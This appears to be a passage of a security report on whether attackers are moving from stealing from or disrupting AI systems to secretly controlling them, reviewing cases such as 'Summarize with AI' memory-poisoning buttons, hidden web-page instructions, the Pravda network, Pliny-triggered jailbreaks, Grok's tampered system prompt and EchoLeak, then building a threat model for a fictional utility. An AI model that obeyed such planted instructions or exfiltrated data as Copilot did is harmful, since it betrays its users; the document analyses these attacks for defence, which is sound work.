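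The attackers exposed themselves before they got that far. The controllers use redundant processors that check one another, and when a check failed, they shut the plant down. The plant had already shut down that June, and staff had blamed a mechanical fault. The owner called in investigators only after the second shutdown, in August, and they found the malware.

The plant stopped because the attackers made a mistake, so the shutdown was not clearly a success for the safety system, even though nobody was hurt. If the attackers had quietly disabled the controllers, the plant would have kept running normally without its last barrier, and the operators would have had no reason to suspect a problem until they needed the controllers.

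The controllers were also less independent than they could have been. Each had a physical key switch that could stop anyone from loading a new program over the network, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed loading.

An attacker who manipulates a learned model to cause serious damage would often need a second operation like Triton, against different equipment and with different skills. That is a good reason to keep safety systems, and to keep learned models out of them. If a process reaches a dangerous pressure once a year and the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, engineers can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years, provided the two events are unrelated. An attacker who controls both can make them happen together, so engineers assessing the risk also need to know who can reprogram the safety controller and whether anyone has checked its key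 switch.

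## Are attackers moving from theft and disruption to control?

Some security researchers believe that attackers have begun to turn from theft and disruption to control. Smith and Ingram write that attackers "are shifting their objectives" towards manipulating what AI systems produce. They give no count of incidents. The new objectives they list are slower systems, floods of false alarms and lower accuracy, which are mostly disruption as this report uses the term. The real incidents they describe, such as the malicious files on Hugging Face and the fake PyTorch component, involved malware or theft. Later in the paper they make the much weaker claim that attackers "can now focus" on a model's behaviour.

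The argument for a shift is that control of a model becomes more valuable as people give models more authority, and that attackers can gain this control and keep it hidden, so they are turning to it. The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because attackers may have easier ways to get what they want.

### Value and feasibility

Banerjee and Aarne support the first premise with evidence about the US government. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, and their number from 254 to 657. They also cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

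These figures measure spending and use, not authority. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo every morning hasn't given it power over anything. Permissions are a better guide because they determine what an attacker can do with a hijacked system. Hijacking an assistant with access to the windows and the boiler lets an attacker operate both, whereas a chatbot that only writes text lets them change only the text. More and more models can run commands, send messages and spend money, so the first premise seems right.

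Not every attacker necessarily has a good reason to act yet. Banerjee and Aarne think states were unlikely to put much effort into degrading the AI models of the time, because weapons programmes didn't yet depend on them. They expect this to change as AI becomes more important to the military.

Experiments support the second premise well. Researchers have planted harmful commands in agents through training data, flipped single bits to add a backdoor, and steered assistants with a calendar invitation. But these experiments mostly measured whether an attack worked, not whether an operator would have noticed it over several months. The best evidence that manipulation can stay hidden for years still comes from fast16 and Stuxnet, which targeted ordinary software.

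### Businesses, pranksters and propagandists

Some of the best-documented attempts to control AI systems come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations on other topics.

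Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were real businesses, several of them in health or finance, and one sold security products. Website owners can add these buttons with free software, which its makers advertise as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", meaning a way to promote a site in language models' answers as search engine optimisation does in Google's results.

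This is control, because the assistant keeps working and its user doesn't know why it recommends one supplier. However, Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance director who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

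Google looked for hidden instructions on web pages to find out what real attackers want. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages a month. According to SecurityWeek, they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Most came from individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google did not find the advanced methods that researchers had recently published. Some pages contained instructions for a visiting assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which would be disruption, but Google thought this was unlikely to work.

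Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is some evidence of a trend, but a 32% rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The malicious category also includes the file deletions, so the rise isn't all in attempts at control. Google searched for known patterns, so it could have missed new ones, and the archive leaves out most social media.

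A much larger effort may be under way in propaganda. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spreads pro-Russian material across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, suspects that the articles are aimed at language models and calls this tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

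A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots supported false claims far less often. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about false Russian claims, repeating them several times and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Going by the study's percentages, Google's Gemini gave 14 of those 21, and the other three chatbots supported the claim in 7 of their 312 answers (about 2%). Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable media hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into "data voids", topics on which a search finds only unreliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full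 set.

They are probably right that ordinary users rarely see this material. Their case against deliberate manipulation is weaker. They reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, but someone who plants false stories should expect the most success on topics nobody else has written about. The study notes that people can create these "data voids" on purpose. A link found by a live web search also reveals little about what a model learned in training.

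The network's intent remains uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers from the American Sunlight Project call it "potential". Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to accident and others to deliberate corruption. In a post that preceded his report with Aarne, Banerjee writes that he found no good evidence that the network's articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. Developers can exclude the known sites by name, as the TildeOpen team did.

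### DeepSeek, Grok and Copilot

DeepSeek R1 is the usual example of poisoning outside the laboratory. A researcher known only as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, which are texts that get models to ignore their restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's online name, even though the model had no internet connection. They conclude that R1 had been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks.

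That may be true, but they infer it from the model's reply. They cite nothing from DeepSeek about its training data, and they don't report trying the same prompt with an invented name. If an invented name had worked just as well, Pliny's collection would not have been the cause. The Stack reports a similar claim by Pliny about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said that model had found the planted text through its search tool, which would make the attack a prompt injection.

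Banerjee and Aarne present the poisoning of R1 as an established fact. Banerjee's earlier post used a different example, xAI's Grok 4, which had trained on posts from the social network X. He writes that so many of these posts contained Pliny's jailbreaks that a prompt with little more than the name Pliny removed the model's restrictions, an effect he calls inadvertent. In both cases, the person who types the prompt knows what it is for, so both resemble misuse more than hidden control of a system that somebody else trusts.

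Grok is also the clearest case of somebody changing a working system. In May 2025, it began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that one user had only asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every question. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that someone had got around its review process. The company promised to introduce new checks on its employees, publish the system prompt and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February.

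Anyone on X could see that Grok's behaviour had changed, but the explanation comes only from xAI. If that explanation is accurate, an insider gained control of a widely used model by editing some text. The person made almost no effort to hide the change, since a chatbot that brings up South Africa in an answer about HBO will attract attention within hours.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. The security firm Aim Security showed that an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot collected private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. The attack used control of Copilot to steal data, and the researchers had to get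 past several of Microsoft's defences to make it work. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists exploitation as "none".

| Case | Who did it | Aim | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | 31 businesses | Control, to win customers | Good for the attempts, weak for their effect |
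| Hidden instructions on web pages | Mostly pranksters and experimenters | Mixed, including disruption | Good for the attempts, though few seemed likely to work |
| Pravda network | A pro-Russian network | Possibly control | Good for the websites, disputed for the intent, weak for any effect on training |
| DeepSeek R1 | A researcher | Removal of restrictions | The behaviour was reported, but its cause is a guess |
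| Grok's instructions | Probably someone inside xAI | Control | Good for the behaviour, but only xAI's word for the cause |
| EchoLeak | Security researchers | Extraction by means of control | A demonstration, with no exploitation known in June 2025 |

None of these cases involved a power grid, a water plant or other infrastructure, and in none was a criminal gang or hostile state shown to have planted a backdoor in a model that people were using. The cases show that people try to control AI systems, mostly by simple methods and often to sell something, but not that anyone gave up theft or ransomware to do so. There is better evidence that attackers have adopted AI as a tool. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use it in their cyber operations, which can make theft faster or cheaper without changing the attackers' aim.

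### What incident counts can show

If attackers' aims were shifting, the mix of recorded incidents should change too, but the large annual surveys still mostly record theft and disruption. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers the year to October 2024, found ransomware in 44% of 12,195 confirmed breaches, up from 32% a year earlier. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, examined 4,875 incidents from the year to June 2025 and found that 77% were attempts to overwhelm a website or service with traffic.

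These surveys are poorly suited to finding attacks on behaviour, though. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached someone who shouldn't have it. If an attack made a fraud filter approve one customer's payments but exposed no data, Verizon would not count it among its 12,195 breaches.

Attacks also differ in how likely they are to become known. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, whereas someone who secretly controls a model wants nobody to find out. If there were 1,000 thefts and 100 hidden attacks on behaviour in a year, and 60% of the thefts and 5% of the hidden attacks came to light, the records would show 600 thefts and 5 attacks on behaviour, a ratio of 120 to 1 instead of the true 10 to 1. If investigators improved and found 10% of the hidden attacks, the recorded number would double even though attackers had changed nothing. Recorded counts alone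 therefore can't establish whether hidden attacks are rare or becoming more common.

Banerjee makes a similar point about states that sabotage each other's technology. He knows of few public examples and suspects survivorship bias, since the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. That is a good reason to be cautious about low numbers, but it isn't evidence of a shift, because the public record would also be empty if there were no hidden attacks. At best, an empty record sets an upper limit on the number of attacks. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, there would be about a one in twenty chance that 58 attacks all stayed hidden, but at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly be discovered. The actual limit can't be calculated because nobody knows the real chance of discovery.

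Even the known cases are easy to miscount. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft had found 50 requests from 31 companies.

### Why many attackers may stay with what works

Attackers tend to prefer simple methods. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Many academic attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which shows how to adjust an input so that a model gives the answer the attacker wants. According to Smith and Ingram, someone who already has access to a system can often reach the same goal more easily through an ordinary cyber attack. For example, a thief inside a bank's payment system could add his account to the list of trusted ones instead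 of calculating a payment that would fool the fraud filter.

This is a strong argument against expecting sophisticated attacks everywhere, but it is about attackers' methods rather than their aims. The thief who edits the list still wants control. Whoever changed Grok's instructions didn't have to calculate anything, and neither do the companies with summary buttons.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations have to trade off speed, the intensity of their effects, and the attacker's control over those effects. He studied five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that this trade-off limited the value of all of them.

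Attacks on learned models seem to have the same problem. Someone who poisons public text may have to wait months for the next training run, and can't be sure what the model will learn. An attack that affects more software is also more likely to be discovered. Banerjee imagines a backdoor that adds flaws to all American software, but doubts it would get through testing unnoticed. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only software that contains the phrase.

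Criminals have another reason to hold back. Banerjee and Aarne leave them off their list of main threats because ransomware and theft pay better and take less skill. In one scheme they consider, an attacker poisons a model that investment funds use so that it favours certain shares, and buys those shares before the funds do. The attacker couldn't predict how far the funds would follow the model, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract regulators' attention.

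They think states are the most likely attackers, because states have the money, the skills and a strategic motive, although getting caught could damage their diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Terrorist groups might try too, but probably with crude methods that are easier to detect.

Their view of criminals is convincing for the most advanced general-purpose models, which they wrote about. It is less convincing for a bank's fraud filter, where a wrong answer can put money directly into a thief's account. The summary buttons also show that people will try to manipulate even leading assistants for profit if it costs almost nothing.

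The other reply is that an attacker can prepare an attack once and use it at many sites that share a model. Suppose the preparation costs C, and the attack has a chance p of working at each site and is worth V wherever it works. On average, the attacker makes a profit if the number of sites N satisfies

N > C / (p × V).

If C were $500,000, p were 20% and V were $10,000 (all invented figures), the attacker would need more than 250 sites to expect a profit. He would expect to lose nearly all his money at a single site and to make $1.5 million at 1,000 sites. The threshold falls in proportion to the cost of preparation, so if the attack cost $5,000 to prepare, three sites would be enough.

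However, each site also gives someone a chance to notice. If every site independently had a 1% chance of discovering the attack, the chance that at least one of 250 would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The supplier could then withdraw the model everywhere. That would be a serious problem for a criminal who needs a steady income from the attack, but less of a problem for a state that wants to cause power shortages in several regions on one evening, because the damage would be done before anyone withdrew the model. Reuse is therefore a stronger reason to worry about states than about criminals.

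### Stealing a model in order to control it

Control could also become more common without theft becoming rarer, because stealing a model can be the first step towards controlling it. An attacker without a copy has to learn about the model by sending it queries, as Smith and Ingram explain, and the owner may notice an unusual series of them. An attacker with a copy can practise as often as he likes on his own computer, where the owner can't monitor him. Some attacks, such as OneFlip, are impractical without a copy.

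Attackers can also steal things other than the model. In Banerjee and Aarne's story about the coding agent, the spies first steal engineers' passwords, use them to study how the company filters its training data, and then write poisoned examples that will pass the filters. If the company had discovered the break-in at that point, its incident report would probably have described a theft of passwords and internal documents, and a survey would have counted it as extraction.

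A company that discovers such a theft should therefore consider what the thief could do to the systems still running. New passwords may keep him out of the network, but he still has his copy of the model. Retraining the model would make an attack prepared on that copy less reliable, though not useless, since an attack that works on one model often works on a similar one.

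## Building a threat model around what must not happen

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what access they have, what they could do with that access and what would stop them. Many security teams start from a list of assets, such as servers, databases, accounts and network links. For each one, they ask who might steal it, change it without permission or make it unavailable.

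This suits extraction and disruption, where the attacker usually has to reach something the company owns, but it suits attacks on behaviour less well. When the contractor in the earlier example added a false note about a pump alarm, every server at the water company was running, every password was secret, and he had permission to add notes. An inspector checking the asset list would have found nothing wrong, even though the technicians were ignoring an alarm that mattered.

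Lists of attack types have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out the dangerous outcome. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid incident in which an assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. They observe that a conventional taxonomy would split the incident among prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and other headings. Each label fits part of the incident, but someone who read only the labels wouldn't learn that an operator was about to switch the wrong equipment.

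### From resources to objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues divide a system into three layers. Resources are what an asset list usually covers, along with things such as prompts and sensors. Behaviour is what the system does because of its learned models. Operational objectives are the outcomes it has to preserve. For their assistant in a security operations centre, the ticket database is a resource, the urgency rating the assistant gives an alert is behaviour, and the objective is that serious incidents reach a human analyst.

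Allahbakhsh and colleagues write about penetration testing, in which a company has people attack its systems to find out whether real attackers could. Testers usually succeed by getting access they shouldn't have, such as an administrator's account. For systems that depend on learned models, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also count it as penetration if an attacker can realistically get the model to behave in a way that defeats an operational objective. The tester must state which attacker she is playing, because changing a model's weights is realistic for someone who has broken into the model store but not for an ordinary user.

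The method has six steps, which they illustrate with the security assistant:

1. The team writes down the objectives in a form it can test. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. "Nobody closes or downgrades a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation" is specific enough.
2. It lists the behaviour that affects each objective. This includes the assistant's summaries and ratings, and also what happens to them afterwards, because a later control may catch a wrong summary.
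3. It works out how the attacker could influence that behaviour. In the example he is an outsider with no password. But an intruder chooses the names of his own files and websites, the company's logs record those names, and the assistant reads the logs. He therefore gets to write part of the evidence about himself.
4. It decides in advance what counts as failure. Leaving signs of a break-in out of the summary would count, but a clumsy sentence wouldn't.
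5. It runs the test on an alert without any planted text, to confirm that the assistant normally gets it right, and then on the same alert with the text added. Because a language model's answers vary, it repeats the test many times.
6. It reports the whole path from the attacker's access to the failed objective, with the number of trials, the success rate and the settings. "The model was fooled" is not an acceptable finding.

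Their suggested remedies for the assistant include requiring an analyst to confirm any downgrade and comparing each summary with the alert's original fields. Both can work even if the planted text has already influenced the assistant. They describe the test but report no results from it, so the paper proposes a method without showing that it finds more than an ordinary penetration test would.

### When the model is simply wrong

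Models also make mistakes without an attacker, and if any failed objective counted as penetration, every bad forecast might be a breach. Allahbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by requiring a feasible path from an attacker, and they sort test results into five outcomes. Suppose a tester plants a false note to make an assistant hide an alarm:

| What the tester finds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The alarm repeatedly disappears when the note is there | Confirmed penetration |
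| It disappears only if the assistant also has permission to merge alarms | Conditional penetration |
| The note changes the wording, but the alarm stays at the top | Behavioural susceptibility |
| It disappears just as often without the note | Model failure unrelated to security |
| It never disappears | No penetration observed under the tested conditions |

This is a good answer for tests, because the tester knows whether she planted a note. It is less useful after a real incident, when the operator has a wrong output and doesn't know whether anybody caused it. Under this definition, the operator can't call the incident a penetration until an investigator finds the path, which may never happen.

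Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how the company words its objectives. If forecasts must be accurate, an attacker who shifts one by a tenth of a percent has arguably succeeded, whereas an objective that requires only that the power stays on does not cover an attack that makes the utility overpay for electricity all year. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that specifying objectives is an unsolved problem, partly because it involves judgements about what is acceptable.

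The paper presents conventional penetration as a special case of its definition, but theft fits awkwardly because a thief who copies a model's weights hasn't changed the behaviour of the owner's copy. A company that tested only for bad behaviour could miss the theft altogether, so it also needs to keep its ordinary security tests, as the paper recommends.

### Two catalogues of attacks

A team working out how an attacker might influence its models can draw on public catalogues. One is *ATLAS* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems and comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are immediate goals such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The techniques include poisoning training data, copying a model by querying it and overloading an AI service, so the catalogue covers control, theft and disruption.

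ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with banks, security firms and other companies helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that new editions now come out monthly. In one technique added in July 2026, an attacker alters the template that assembles the text a model receives. The template is packed in the same file as the model, but the weights stay the same, so checking only the weights would miss the change. A team that wrote its threat model a year earlier wouldn't have found this technique in ATLAS.

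MITRE labels techniques "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which helps users tell emerging threats from mature ones. Hiding malware in a model file is "realized", whereas poisoning a model to change its behaviour is only "demonstrated". This fits the real cases described earlier. Poisoning training data is also labelled "realized", but that entry covers biased and degraded models as well as backdoors, so the label doesn't show that a criminal or a state has used a backdoor.

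The other catalogue, ATT&CK for ICS, covers attacks on industrial control systems. MITRE (2020) released it for industries such as power, oil refining and wastewater treatment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) put the October 2026 edition at 12 tactics and 78 techniques, with new entries on attacks against American water utilities. One of the tactics, Impact, describes what attackers finally do to a plant. Several of its techniques match the three aims closely:

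| Aim | Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Theft of Operational Information | Copies design documents, schedules or similar material |
| Disruption | Denial of Control, Loss of Control | Stops operators from commanding the process, briefly or lastingly |
| Disruption | Denial of View, Loss of View | Stops operators from seeing the state of the process |
| Control | Manipulation of Control | Changes settings or sends commands of his own |
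| Control | Manipulation of View | Gives operators or controllers false information |

The name "Loss of Control" can mislead, because operators can't command the process but the attacker may not be able to either. In the terms used here, it is disruption. An operator who loses her view of the process to a blank screen knows she has a problem, but one with a false view may not. At Natanz, operators saw normal readings because Stuxnet replayed old data to them.

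Some techniques fit more than one aim. MITRE also lists Damage to Property, which can follow from either disruption or control. In Loss of Safety, an attacker disrupts a safety system but leaves the plant running. The attacker may be preparing a more serious attack, as investigators suspected in the Triton case.

A team can use ATLAS to trace an attack as far as the model's wrong output and ATT&CK for ICS to describe its effect on the plant. The step between the two is harder to find in either framework. ATLAS describes the resulting damage only in broad categories, which MITRE's *External Harms* lists as financial, reputational, user and societal harm. ATT&CK for ICS focuses on levels 0 to 2 of a plant, according to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), whereas language models typically work in the offices at levels 4 and 5. An operator who follows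 an assistant's bad advice sends an authorised command from her own console while her instruments show true readings. The ATT&CK for ICS technique "Manipulation of Control" hardly fits this, so the team has to write its own description of the step.

### A threat model for one utility

The invented utility from the forecasting example needs 10,000 MW on a cold evening and holds 500 MW in reserve. Here it also has four million customers and uses two learned models. One of them, the forecaster, predicts the next day's demand from the utility's own meter records and a temperature forecast bought from a weather company. Staff then buy power to match the prediction.

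The other model is a control-room assistant, a language model that an outside vendor runs. A storm can set off 300 alarms in ten minutes, and the assistant groups them and puts the most urgent first. It also uses maintenance notes and manufacturers' bulletins to answer questions. It can't send commands to equipment.

The utility starts by asking its operators, field crews and power buyers what must not happen. They can answer without knowing anything about AI. The security team then works backwards from each outcome to an attacker who could bring it about, with the worst outcome first:

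| What must not happen | Behaviour that could cause it | Attacker and access | Influence path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line goes live while a crew is working on it | The assistant says the crew has left | A contractor who may add maintenance notes | He adds a false note, and the assistant repeats it |
| An overheating transformer goes unnoticed | The assistant leaves its alarm out of the summary | An outsider with a manufacturer's stolen password | He posts a bulletin that calls such alarms false |
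| Demand exceeds supply on a cold evening | The forecast comes out 6% low | An intruder at the weather company | He makes the coming evening look too warm |
| The utility overpays for power all year | Every forecast comes out 1% high | An employee whom a power seller has bribed | She alters meter records before the forecaster's next training |
| Plans of the grid reach an outsider | The assistant quotes restricted documents | A contractor with an ordinary login | He asks the assistant, which can search files that he can't open |
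| The control room can't cope with a storm | The assistant stops answering | A ransomware gang | It encrypts the vendor's servers |

For each of these outcomes, the team writes down how it would notice an attack, what it could check the model against and what it would do without the model. The last column compares these answers with a conventional list of the utility's own assets.

| What must not happen | Sign of an attack | Independent check | Fallback | Would an asset list show it? |
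|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line goes live | The note doesn't match the crew's own log | The crew leader confirms by phone and removes her padlock from the switch | The line stays off | No |
| A transformer overheats | The original alarm list has an alarm that the summary lacks | A fixed rule displays every transformer alarm | Operators use the original list | No |
| Demand exceeds supply | Two weather forecasts disagree by more than 2°C | A second weather source, then afternoon meter readings | Plan for the colder forecast | Only if the attacker edits the model or data at the utility |
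| The utility overpays | Forecasts are too high on average | An older model, trained before the change | Use the older model | Yes, if it covers edits by authorised staff |
| Plans leak | Someone asks about sites where he doesn't work | File permissions that apply to the person asking | Switch off document search | Partly: the files, but perhaps not the route through the assistant |
| The assistant stops | No answer | None needed, since the failure is obvious | Operators use the original list | Yes, if it includes the vendor's service |

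The ranking puts danger to life first, then damage that takes months to repair, then customers without power, and then financial loss and preparation for later attacks. A live line could kill someone. The transformer supplies 60,000 homes. If operators miss the alarm, a relay should disconnect the transformer before it burns, but the homes may then lose power for six hours while engineers reroute the supply, a total of 360,000 customer-hours. If the relay fails as well, the utility could wait more than a year for a replacement transformer.

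The low forecast leaves the utility 100 MW short, so it might have to disconnect 1% of its customers, about 40,000, for two hours, or 80,000 customer-hours. The high forecast causes no disconnections. If average demand is 7,000 MW, buying 1% too much means an extra 70 MW in every hour of the year, or about 613,000 megawatt-hours. If the utility resells it at a loss of $10 per megawatt-hour, it loses about $6 million.

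Ranking by consequence first makes sense because engineers can estimate the size of an outage, while nobody has good figures for how often attackers try such attacks. Likelihood should still affect how much the utility spends on each defence. Overpayment is fourth on the list, but it may be the most likely of the top four because it brings the attacker a steady income.

An asset list would miss the two worst outcomes and the most likely version of the third, because in these cases the attacker doesn't break into anything the utility owns. A thorough list would include the weather feed, but a team that rated assets by how secret they are and what happens when they stop would probably rate it low, since temperature forecasts are public and easy to replace. The feed is dangerous only because of how the forecaster uses it. This example is invented, so it can't show how often real asset lists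 have such gaps, but any list confined to the company's own property will tend to miss attacks that start elsewhere.

Writing out the path also shows how strong a check has to be. Suppose the forecaster adds 150 MW for every degree of cold. To make the forecast 600 MW too low, the intruder has to make the evening look 4°C warmer than it will be. If the utility plans for the colder forecast whenever its two sources disagree by more than 2°C, an intruder who controls one source can hide at most

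2 × 150 = 300 MW,

provided the other source is right. The reserve covers that, with 200 MW to spare. The rule has a cost, because honest forecasts also disagree when a cold front is on its way. If they differ by 3°C and the warmer one turns out to be right, the utility has bought 450 MW it didn't need.

The utility can test the assistant by replaying old storms on a separate system. Suppose it uses 50 recordings that include a genuine transformer alarm, and the assistant reports the alarm every time. When the false bulletin is added, the assistant leaves the alarm out of 12 summaries, or 24%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, and even 14% is far too high for this objective. If the bulletin had caused no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, so the utility would want the fixed rule in either case.

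Allahbakhsh and colleagues group defences into layers, which helps a team see whether it has put all its effort into one layer. For the transformer alarm, the utility could ask the manufacturer to protect its account better, have the assistant show where each claim comes from, and remove the assistant's ability to drop alarms. The rule of displaying every transformer alarm protects the objective and still works if all the other defences fail. It also makes the display longer, which is a drawback in a storm, so the utility should reserve such rules for a few kinds of alarm.

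### What governments ask for

The official guidance mentioned earlier, on where AI sits in a plant, is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies ask operators to keep an inventory of AI components and whatever relies on them, log inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behaviour, and decide when to return to ordinary automation. The fictional utility's checks and fallbacks fit this advice well. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", which would rule out relying on the assistant to report whether a crew has left.

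They mostly start from the AI system and ask what could go wrong with it. A worked example shows the weakness of this approach. In it, a company is considering a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only item under "risk" is replacing equipment too early. Someone who started from what must not happen would first think of the opposite mistake, where the model rates a failing generator as healthy. The example does include requirements for reliable failure detection and data protection, but it contains no attacker and no discussion of who might want a failure to go unnoticed.

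CISA and its partners tell operators to update their threat models with attacks such as data poisoning. They suggest using ATLAS together with the ATT&CK catalogue for company networks. A utility should add ATT&CK for ICS, because the company-network catalogue isn't designed to describe what happens to pumps and power lines. The agencies also warn that current international standards for AI mostly suit office systems, so an operator can't assume that a certified product is safe in a plant.

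In the European Union, part of this is a legal duty. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, safeguards must address poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Because the article covers outputs, a supplier can't comply just by keeping the system running and its data secret.

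But the duty covers less than the utility's threat model. In the supply of electricity and water, the Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components. A forecasting system that staff use to buy power probably isn't one, while an assistant that ranks alarms might be, depending on its intended purpose. The duty also falls mainly on the supplier, who may not know what must not happen in a particular control room. And a contractor with permission to add notes may not count as an unauthorised third party.

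The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A utility that buys an assistant in 2026 therefore can't yet rely on Article 15(5) to make the vendor secure it.

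### Small operators and closed models

Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend test teams whose members understand network security, machine learning, human behaviour and how the plant operates. A water company with thirty employees is unlikely to have such a team and may have nobody who works on security full time. It probably also lacks a separate system on which to replay 50 storms.

Buyers of any size face other limits when a model is closed, meaning that the vendor keeps the weights to itself. They can't compare the file with a trusted hash, search the weights for a backdoor or keep an old version to restore. They may not notice when the vendor changes the model, and any change to the model, its instructions or its documents can make a test out of date. Thapa and colleagues point out that research on AI security often assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while operators have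 black-box systems, old equipment and few opportunities to test. In their hypothetical grid incident, nobody is sure whether the vendor or the operator is responsible, which slows the response.

CISA and its partners suggest dealing with this in the contract. The vendor should explain what AI a product contains and where the models run, tell customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice, and let them switch AI features off. A national grid company may be able to insist on these terms, but a small water company will probably have to accept the standard contract unless it buys jointly with others or a regulator steps in. If the small company can get only one of these terms, the right to switch AI features off is probably the most useful, because using it requires no knowledge of the model. That right is much less useful if staff have forgotten how to work without the AI, which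 the agencies also warn about.

Some AI enters an organisation without a contract. Thapa and colleagues use the term *shadow AI* for systems that employees use without approval or records, such as a public chatbot that a technician asks for help with a fault. These systems are not in any inventory, so the threat model omits them too. Managers are more likely to learn about shadow AI by asking employees what they find useful than by threatening to punish them.

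Even a very small company can write down what must not happen, and it can test its fallbacks without access to the model. One employee plays the assistant and gives the operator on duty the worst answer she might believe, for instance that the low-chlorine alarm is faulty and she can ignore it. The operator then shows what she would do next. If she would measure the chlorine by hand, the company can check that the test kit works and that she knows how to use it. If she would only ask the assistant again, the company needs to give her another way to check the chlorine level.
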